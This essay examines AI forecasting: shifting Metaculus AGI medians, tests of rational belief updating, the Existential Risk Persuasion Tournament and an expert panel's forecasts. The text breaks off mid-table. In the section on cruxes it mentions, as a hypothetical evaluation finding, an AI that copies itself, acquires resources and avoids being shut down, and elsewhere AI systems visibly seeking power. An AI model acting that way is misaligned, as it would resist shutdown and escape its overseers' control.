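The argument for amending a question is that it can stop being useful if it never changes. Few people who look up the general AI forecast want to know whether an AI can assemble a model car, and a test that no longer exists can't be used to resolve the question. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a more flexible approach by listing kinds of tasks instead of relying heavily on particular datasets, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it leaves out physical tasks.

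That would deal with discontinued contests and faulty answer keys, but it would give forecasters more to guess. Researchers tend to write harder tests once AI has passed the old ones. A forecaster in 2026 would have to predict which tests a judge in 2032 will think best, and those may be the ones AI is still failing.

A better compromise is to leave the old question alone and open a second one with improved rules. People can then compare the two medians and see how much of a change comes from the definition. The cost is that forecasters divide their attention, as the 175 people on the long Turing test question and the 1,900 on general AI illustrate. Question writers can also name a substitute in advance, for example by stating which benchmark will replace APPS if developers stop reporting it. (Some expert panels avoid fixed tests altogether and let their members decide later what happened.)

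### The median date since 2020

The medians have moved by decades since the questions opened:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| December 2024 | not available | 2031 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures for 2020 are approximate. 80,000 Hours reports that the forecast for general AI was then 50 years away. The 2020 figure for weakly general AI comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The February 2026 date for weakly general AI is from *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

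The median forecast date for general AI drifted later during 2021, then began moving sharply earlier around the start of 2022. In spring 2022, DeepMind released Chinchilla, a language model that did better than much larger ones because it had trained on more data, and Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Google released the language model PaLM, and OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. The forecasts are too noisy to show whether this shift began before these releases or with them.

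By the end of October 2022, the weakly general median had already come forward by about 23 years, and the general median by about 30. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people often credit with changing expectations about AI, a month later, on 30 November. After ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the general median moved by a smaller amount, from 2040 to the early 2030s.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than the evidence justified. In May 2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would pass all four weakly general tests by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* called this hard to imagine, partly because the gap between existing chatbots and a silver medal seemed huge and partly because GPT-5 was unlikely to be out in time. The question was still open two years after July 2024. One outcome can't show that the crowd was wrong, but the paper's reasons have held up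 well.

During the year to February 2026 the general AI median slipped two years, from 2031 to 2033. Over much the same period, AI progress was faster than most people expected. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all been too cautious. For example, AI reached an 80% METR time horizon of three hours in April 2026, when most forecasters had expected that only by the end of the year. (The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.)

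By July the median had moved earlier again, to November 2030. Todd's comparison has little to do with robots or two-hour conversations, and forecasters who expected AI to pass those tests last had no strong reason to react to a coding result. The July change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the crowd became too cautious in 2025 and then corrected itself.

### Whether the forecasts moved as they should

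Some people extrapolated the steep fall in the general AI median. In 2023 someone fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted date was coming forward by about 5.5 years per year. If that continued, the predicted date would meet the present on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and reached the present on 31 October 2023. The question was still open in July 2026.

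The method fails because nobody should be able to predict, from what forecasters already know, whether a sound forecast will rise or fall on average. If forecasters expect next year's evidence to raise a probability from 30% to 40% on average, they already have reason to say 40%. A sound forecast can still change a great deal when new evidence arrives.

This principle underlies the test of squared changes that Atanasov and colleagues applied to the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive it by comparing a forecast's movement, the sum of its squared changes, with its uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecast goes from p to a new value r, then

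(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. When a forecast has no predictable drift, r equals p on average, so the right side averages zero and the movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. No uncertainty remains when a question resolves, so the expected total movement is the initial p(1 − p).

For example, a forecast that two coin tosses will both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to zero, and the total movement is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

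For a question that starts at 30%, the expected total squared movement is 0.21, whether the answer arrives in one announcement or through a hundred small pieces of news. With a single announcement, the forecast has a 30% chance of jumping to 100%, a squared movement of 0.49, and a 70% chance of dropping to zero, a squared movement of 0.09. The average, weighted by these chances, is 0.21.

Neither possible result of that announcement produces a movement of 0.21, so the test needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the main statistical version of their test only when the observed movement adds up to at least 3, which takes about 15 questions that start at 30%. Fifteen AI questions might still be too few, because one impressive model can shift the forecasts on all of them at once.

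A forecast on a single question has to move a great deal before anyone can call it irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will have total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) above 2.69 less than 5% of the time. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take about eight swings of 40 percentage points each.

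Repeated movement in one direction is even weaker evidence. Suppose a forecast that AI will pass some test by 2030 rises from 30% to 100% in ten equal steps. The total movement is only 0.049, and a rational forecaster could easily produce this pattern. At the first step, the forecast might have had an 81% chance of rising to 37% and a 19% chance of falling to zero, which averages 30%. If every step works the same way, all ten rises happen 30% of the time, matching the initial forecast.

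Across many questions, long climbs with too little movement would suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly. But Augenblick and Rabin designed their test mainly to detect forecasts that swing back towards 50% too often. They note that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one particular outcome, such as the drift towards earlier dates that people suspect on the general AI question.

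The recent medians allow a rough version of the test for one fixed date, 2031. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive by then. Interpolating between the published dates gives about 38% in February 2026 and 53% in July. The squared changes add up to 0.037, while the uncertainty hardly fell, so the forecast moved slightly more than expected under the test. The excess is far below any cutoff for a single question and is almost no evidence about whether the crowd was sound.

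Larger samples are more informative. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to about 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 world events from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, showed almost no excess movement once the researchers had removed very rapid changes. Like a price, the general AI median combines many people's views, so their errors may partly cancel out, though nobody has shown that this happens on questions lasting decades.

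#### Why the median date slips

None of this can be applied directly to a median date. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether they have moved too much, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changes in an expected value could be common under some pattern of evidence. A fall from 2070 to 2031 is not irrational just because it is large.

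A forecaster's median date also moves later as time passes without general AI arriving, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster is certain that general AI will arrive within five years and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. The median is the middle of 2028. If general AI doesn't arrive in 2026, the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the remaining four years, and the median moves six months later, to the end of 2028.

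This is consistent with the rule against predictable drift, because there was also a 20% chance that AI would arrive in 2026, which would have moved the date two years earlier on average. An 80% chance of moving six months later exactly offsets a 20% chance of moving two years earlier, so the expected change in the mean date is zero. The same need not be true of the median, and while a question stays open, observers see only the cases in which the date moved later.

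Part of the slip in 2025 may simply reflect time passing without general AI. According to *Forecasting AGI*, when the median for general AI was mid-2030, the middle half of the distribution ran from 2026 to 2039. If forecasters had given a 10% chance to the following year, its passing without general AI would have moved the median to what had been the 55th percentile. With the probability spread evenly between mid-2030 and 2039, that is roughly 1.7 years later. The true effect was probably smaller, because distributions like this one tend to be densest near the middle, but it still means that a two-year slip requires much less bad news than it seems to.

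The forecast for weakly general AI should slip faster because its date is closer. In July 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that such a system would arrive by 23 September. If none had arrived by then and forecasters had learned nothing else, the median should have moved from September 2027 to about October 2028. A headline saying that experts had "pushed back" their forecast by a year would be accurate but misleading, because the only news would be that no such system had arrived by 23 September.

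### Who forecasts, and when they revise

A crowd's median forecast can also change because new people join, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose three people forecast 2040, 2045 and 2050, so the median is 2045. If two newcomers then forecast 2030 and 2032, the median falls to 2040. The number of forecasters on the general AI question grew from over 1,000 in December 2024 to about 1,900 in July 2026, and newcomers have a particularly large influence because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

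Whether forecasters move the median earlier or later depends on who they are. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and such people may expect general AI sooner. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median 25% chance of general AI by 2048. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance by 2040. The choice of forecasters made more difference to the date than several years of AI progress might have.

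An analyst could measure how far individuals revised their forecasts, separately from changes in who was forecasting, by following only the people who forecast in both periods. However, people who keep returning to a question about AI are probably not typical either.

Forecasters who do return to update their predictions have little to gain. If a question stays open for ten years and the score is an average over that time, a month with an outdated forecast affects less than 1% of the score. The question about long Turing tests could stay open until 2100. Forecasters who expect general AI to transform the world may also not care much about their Metaculus score when it arrives.

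The July distribution for weakly general AI may include outdated forecasts. Its lower quartile was 23 September, so either forecasters saw a 25% chance of success within about three months or some of that probability was on dates that had already passed. The second is quite possible, because people who entered a forecast in 2023 and never returned would still have probability on 2024 and 2025. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

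News probably also affects when forecasters update their predictions. When a new model is released, they return to the question and move their dates earlier. Six months without major news should move the dates later, but nobody has a reason to log in. If forecasters behave this way, the median will be too early after a quiet period and will move later only when something else draws attention to the question.

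In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters who did the same on the general AI question would move their forecasts too far after each small gain on a benchmark and not far enough after a real breakthrough. The long fall in 2022 is consistent with forecasters taking months to absorb strong evidence, but a series of separate surprises would have produced the same curve.

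## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that may not resolve for decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to motivate them with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores a few years ahead to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

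The experts included 32 AI specialists, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear, climate or general risks. The organisers chose them from hundreds of volunteers, so they don't represent their fields. Many members of the effective altruism movement consider AI a grave danger, and about 42% of the experts had been to one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament ran from June to October, in four stages. Participants first forecast privately and then debated in teams, and superforecasters later exchanged arguments with experts. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and awarded prizes for written reasons that persuaded others and made their forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring.

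### Scoring without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two teams and rewarding each person for being close to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research a question carefully and answer honestly can best predict its answer by doing the same research.

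However, people can also win by agreeing on a bad answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three answer zero, nobody gains by switching alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too.

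Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster who reports f loses α × (f − truth)² because she cares about the truth, and π × (f − others' average)² because she wants the prize. Her best report is a weighted average:

f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

In this model, each person has one private piece of evidence, which is as likely to be too high as too low. It is her best guess of both the truth and the others' average, so she reports it honestly.

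The model assumes that forecasters share no starting figure. Suppose instead that everyone has read a survey putting some risk at 5%, and that Anna's own research points to 15%. If she thinks the two sources are equally reliable, her honest answer is 10%. But the others have read the survey but not her research. If everyone is in the same position and cares equally about the truth and the prize, her best answer is 8.3%. If they care only about the prize, her best answer is 5%, and nobody's research affects the result. The tournament's participants did share such figures, because their background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%.

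Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery changes the team's median only if that person shares it and persuades many of the others. To discourage laziness and collusion, they recommend making contributions to team discussions visible and keeping membership anonymous.

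The tournament reduced the pressure to conform by asking each person for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only this prediction counted towards the reciprocal score, so people could hold unusual views without losing money. But the score therefore did not directly reward care in the personal forecasts, which are the ones people quote.

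#### Testing the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win it in a lottery. The table shows the median person's error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

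| | Middle estimate only | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for people's middle estimates and slightly worse for their full range of estimates. Both scoring methods did clearly better than the lottery.

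This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the questions resolved within four weeks, and the superforecasters whom people were trying to match could win money for accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward either group for accuracy, so two groups could reward each other for sharing the same mistake.

### The risk from AI by 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the expert figures for AI are from the AI specialists:

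| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants.

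Estimates this low are sensitive to how organisers ask for them. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. Even a much smaller effect could change 0.38% greatly, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's estimate.

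People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The lower estimates would deserve more weight if these reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, also measured skill at long-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they do. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may already have known each other's opinions.

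#### Why the debate changed so little

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous members, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

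Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. We would expect the same pattern from people who sincerely believe that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

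### Searching for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a better format with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls between 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

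The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

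Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The participants then looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds), mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. They would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't.

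For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer to this question should narrow the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, which would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

A crux can matter to one person without bringing two people's forecasts closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would lower the forecaster's estimate to 6.2%, and a No would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of these estimates is 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it must be if the forecaster is consistent. Many participants found questions that were about as informative as this one, but the two groups mostly found different ones. The concerned group's best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals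 people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power.

#### Agreement about AI, disagreement about speed

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population or making life miserable for most people.

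The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mainly about what would happen soon after powerful AI arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics, who thought such arguments a poor guide to the future.

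A survey after the original tournament also suggests that the arrival date of general AI explains only part of the disagreement. General AI was defined as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The experts who answered gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When asked to assume that general AI would exist by 2070, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%, which is still a sixfold difference.

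### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants had done. On AI, both groups had been far too cautious. The table gives the average probability they had assigned to what happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
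|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts date from the same months as Minerva's jump on MATH. One large surprise on a benchmark didn't prevent the next.

The size of the experts' advantage depends partly on the scoring rule. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, so both look very poor. Their log scores, −3.8 and −2.5, differ more clearly because the experts had thought the result almost four times as likely.

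Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

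The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similar overall accuracy doesn't mean, however, that the groups are equally good sources of forecasts about AI.

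Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The tournament's screening, its prizes and the greater effort of its participants could all have contributed to this gap.

#### People against a trend line

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It did slightly better than assuming no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat extending the trend.

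The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Scores on AI benchmarks can change quickly, and a forecast of no change on MATH would have been far too low. Extending the trend would have avoided that error, but choosing a curve would still have taken judgement. A straight line at the pace Steinhardt had measured in July 2022 passes 100% before the end of 2023, so a usable forecast needs a curve that flattens.

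A trend line is still a useful check on a panel's forecasts. If experts forecast much slower progress than the recent trend, they should be able to name the obstacle they expect. The tournament gives no reason to trust an unexplained forecast of a slowdown just because many skilled people made it.

### Does accuracy now show who is right about 2100?

The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge which long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't helped. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate.

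This result is weaker than it seems because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as about 0.18 (0.4 × √0.2). In a sample of 110 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about 6% of the time. The participants were also all fairly skilled, which makes any link harder to detect. The study can therefore rule out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

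It also combines accuracy on hydrogen prices with accuracy on AI. The four AI results alone favour the experts, who also gave the higher estimates of risk. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities (2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7) gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but only if the four outcomes are independent. They are closely related, because MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and the methods that raised those scores also helped with the olympiad. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

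Someone who initially trusts both groups equally on extinction from AI would average their forecasts of 0.38% and 3% to get 1.7%. Evidence of 3 to 1 in the experts' favour raises this to 2.3%, and evidence of 65 to 1 raises it to 3.0%. This calculation assumes that the group with the better forecasts of AI progress is also right about extinction, which matters more than whether the questions are independent. The later project gives reason to doubt that assumption, because its sceptics and concerned participants both expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about whether it would kill people.

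The AI results are a good reason to distrust superforecasters' AI timelines where they are longer than the experts'. The results give much weaker support to the experts' estimate of the danger from AI, and the superforecasters' record in world politics gives no stronger support to their own estimate. Anyone who uses these forecasts should quote both groups' medians and note that the forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release.

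More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a No would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Either answer would depend on Bostrom's judgement and would not show whether general AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

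## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament recorded what people believed in 2022, so it can't show how they reacted to ChatGPT or to anything later. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can track how beliefs change, because it surveys the same people every month and is due to run for at least three years. When it published its first report, in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

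Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme, such as science, robotics or the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in the ninth wave, which was about catastrophes, gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The median AI specialist in the 2022 tournament had given 12% by 2100, but that forecast had a later end date and came from a different group of people.

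### Choosing the experts

The panel's organisers started from lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult, whereas the tournament's experts had volunteered. Murphy and colleagues count 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers on the panel. Twelve of the panellists had appeared in TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

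Of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' full list, 280 completed a survey. Members could also recommend colleagues. In the first wave, 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited.

The organisers correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If they corrected only for lab employment, each lab employee's answer would count 2.25 times (18/8). In practice, they also adjust for age, gender, education, experience, continent and ties to effective altruism, and they give each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight.

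The weighting hardly changed the main results, which is reassuring, but it can't correct for differences within a group. If the lab employees who declined expect much faster progress than those who joined, giving double weight to those who joined won't reveal the difference.

Computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. This is surprising if, as people often assume, economists are sceptical about AI and AI company employees are excited about it. The experts disagreed a great deal, but mostly within each profession.

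### From many answers to one forecast

For most questions, the institute reports the median expert's middle estimate. When people divide 100% among several outcomes, it reports the mean, because medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts assign probabilities of 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/20/70 to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 70%.

A median also hides how far apart the experts are. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave a middle estimate of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. Each expert was also unsure of their own answer. To measure both kinds of doubt together, the organisers use a standard result in statistics:

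total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Across the panel's numerical questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. For example, suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their own variances is 100 and the variance between their forecasts is also 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total.

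The background data that organisers supply can also change what a forecast implies. Organisers told panellists that AI was assisting with about 2% of work hours, so a forecast of 18% meant a ninefold increase. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range centred on 4.1%, and the same forecast now implies an increase of just over four times.

To score the low, middle and high estimates, the organisers use a rule that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other:

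penalty = q × (outcome − estimate), if the outcome is higher than the estimate

penalty = (1 − q) × (estimate − outcome), if it is lower

Here q is 0.25 for the low estimate, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.75 for the high one. An expert whose low estimate for a benchmark is 60% gets a penalty of 7.5 if the score turns out to be 50%, but only 2.5 if it is 70%. Raising a low estimate by one point adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome is lower and reduces it by 0.25 if the outcome is higher. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 25% chance of being lower, so experts minimize their expected penalty by giving the low estimate they believe.

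### Forecasts that events overtook

In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the organisers asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

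A reader pointed out under that post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a model with an independent 14% chance of solving each one would solve five or more about 5% of the time by luck. If ten such models tried, at least one would solve that many about 39% of the time. The miss is therefore weaker evidence about programming ability than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests. It was still a forecasting error, because the question was about the best score by any AI and forecasters should have allowed for lucky scores.

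The forecasts of the METR time horizon went out of date even faster. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the wave began was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already more than 80% of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

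The panel's longer-range answers are harder to defend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert expected it by 2030, which implies a doubling time of more than three years from 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. The medians for the two questions may come from different people. Progress may well slow, but the tournament gave little reason to trust forecasts of a slowdown unless the forecasters can name what would cause it.

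#### FrontierMath and its faulty answers

In the first wave, when the record on FrontierMath was 19%, the experts forecast 75% by 2030. The record had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected benchmark.

The panel's question covers only the three easier tiers, as they stood in April 2025. If the problems change, the rules call for testing AI systems on the original version where possible. This prevents a revised benchmark from changing the question, but it also preserves the errors that Epoch AI later found in 42% of the problems. If each of those errors led to a wrong answer in the key, and the easier tiers had the same share of them, an AI that made no mathematical mistakes would score only 58%. The experts' forecast of 75% could then turn out too high under the rules, even if AI's mathematical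 ability had improved much faster than they expected.

#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025 the panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

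In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. If that counts, the median forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81 and the one for 2030 has 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the history of the prize would suggest if AI helped with any new solution but did not make solutions more frequent. Mathematicians had solved one of the prize problems in 25 years. If that rate is steady, the chance of another solution within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25), which gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. A single solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the experts may have reasoned quite differently.

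Many panellists who gave low forecasts considered the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible because of the delay in awarding the prize, not necessarily because they doubted AI's ability. They noted that the prize's organisers must wait at least two years after a solution is published, and that the wait for the one solved problem was more than seven years. If the question depends on an award, a proof published in November 2026 can't count before late 2028.

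Others with low forecasts argued that current AI only matches patterns, or that the problems would require "deep conceptual breakthroughs". The Riemann proof is strong evidence against their view, but not against forecasts that were low because of the prize rules. A reader could not tell from the numbers alone which forecasters had misjudged AI.

### How the same people changed their minds

The panel's organisers know who answered each time, so they can tell whether answers shifted because members changed their minds or because the membership changed. In the eighth wave, they repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

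Panellists answered using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. It has ten levels, with credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 (a "technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the organisers calculated each person's expected level. Someone who split their probability equally between levels 7 and 9 would have an expected level of 8.

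Over nine months, the average expected level changed as follows among people who answered both times:

| | First wave (2025) | Eighth wave (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
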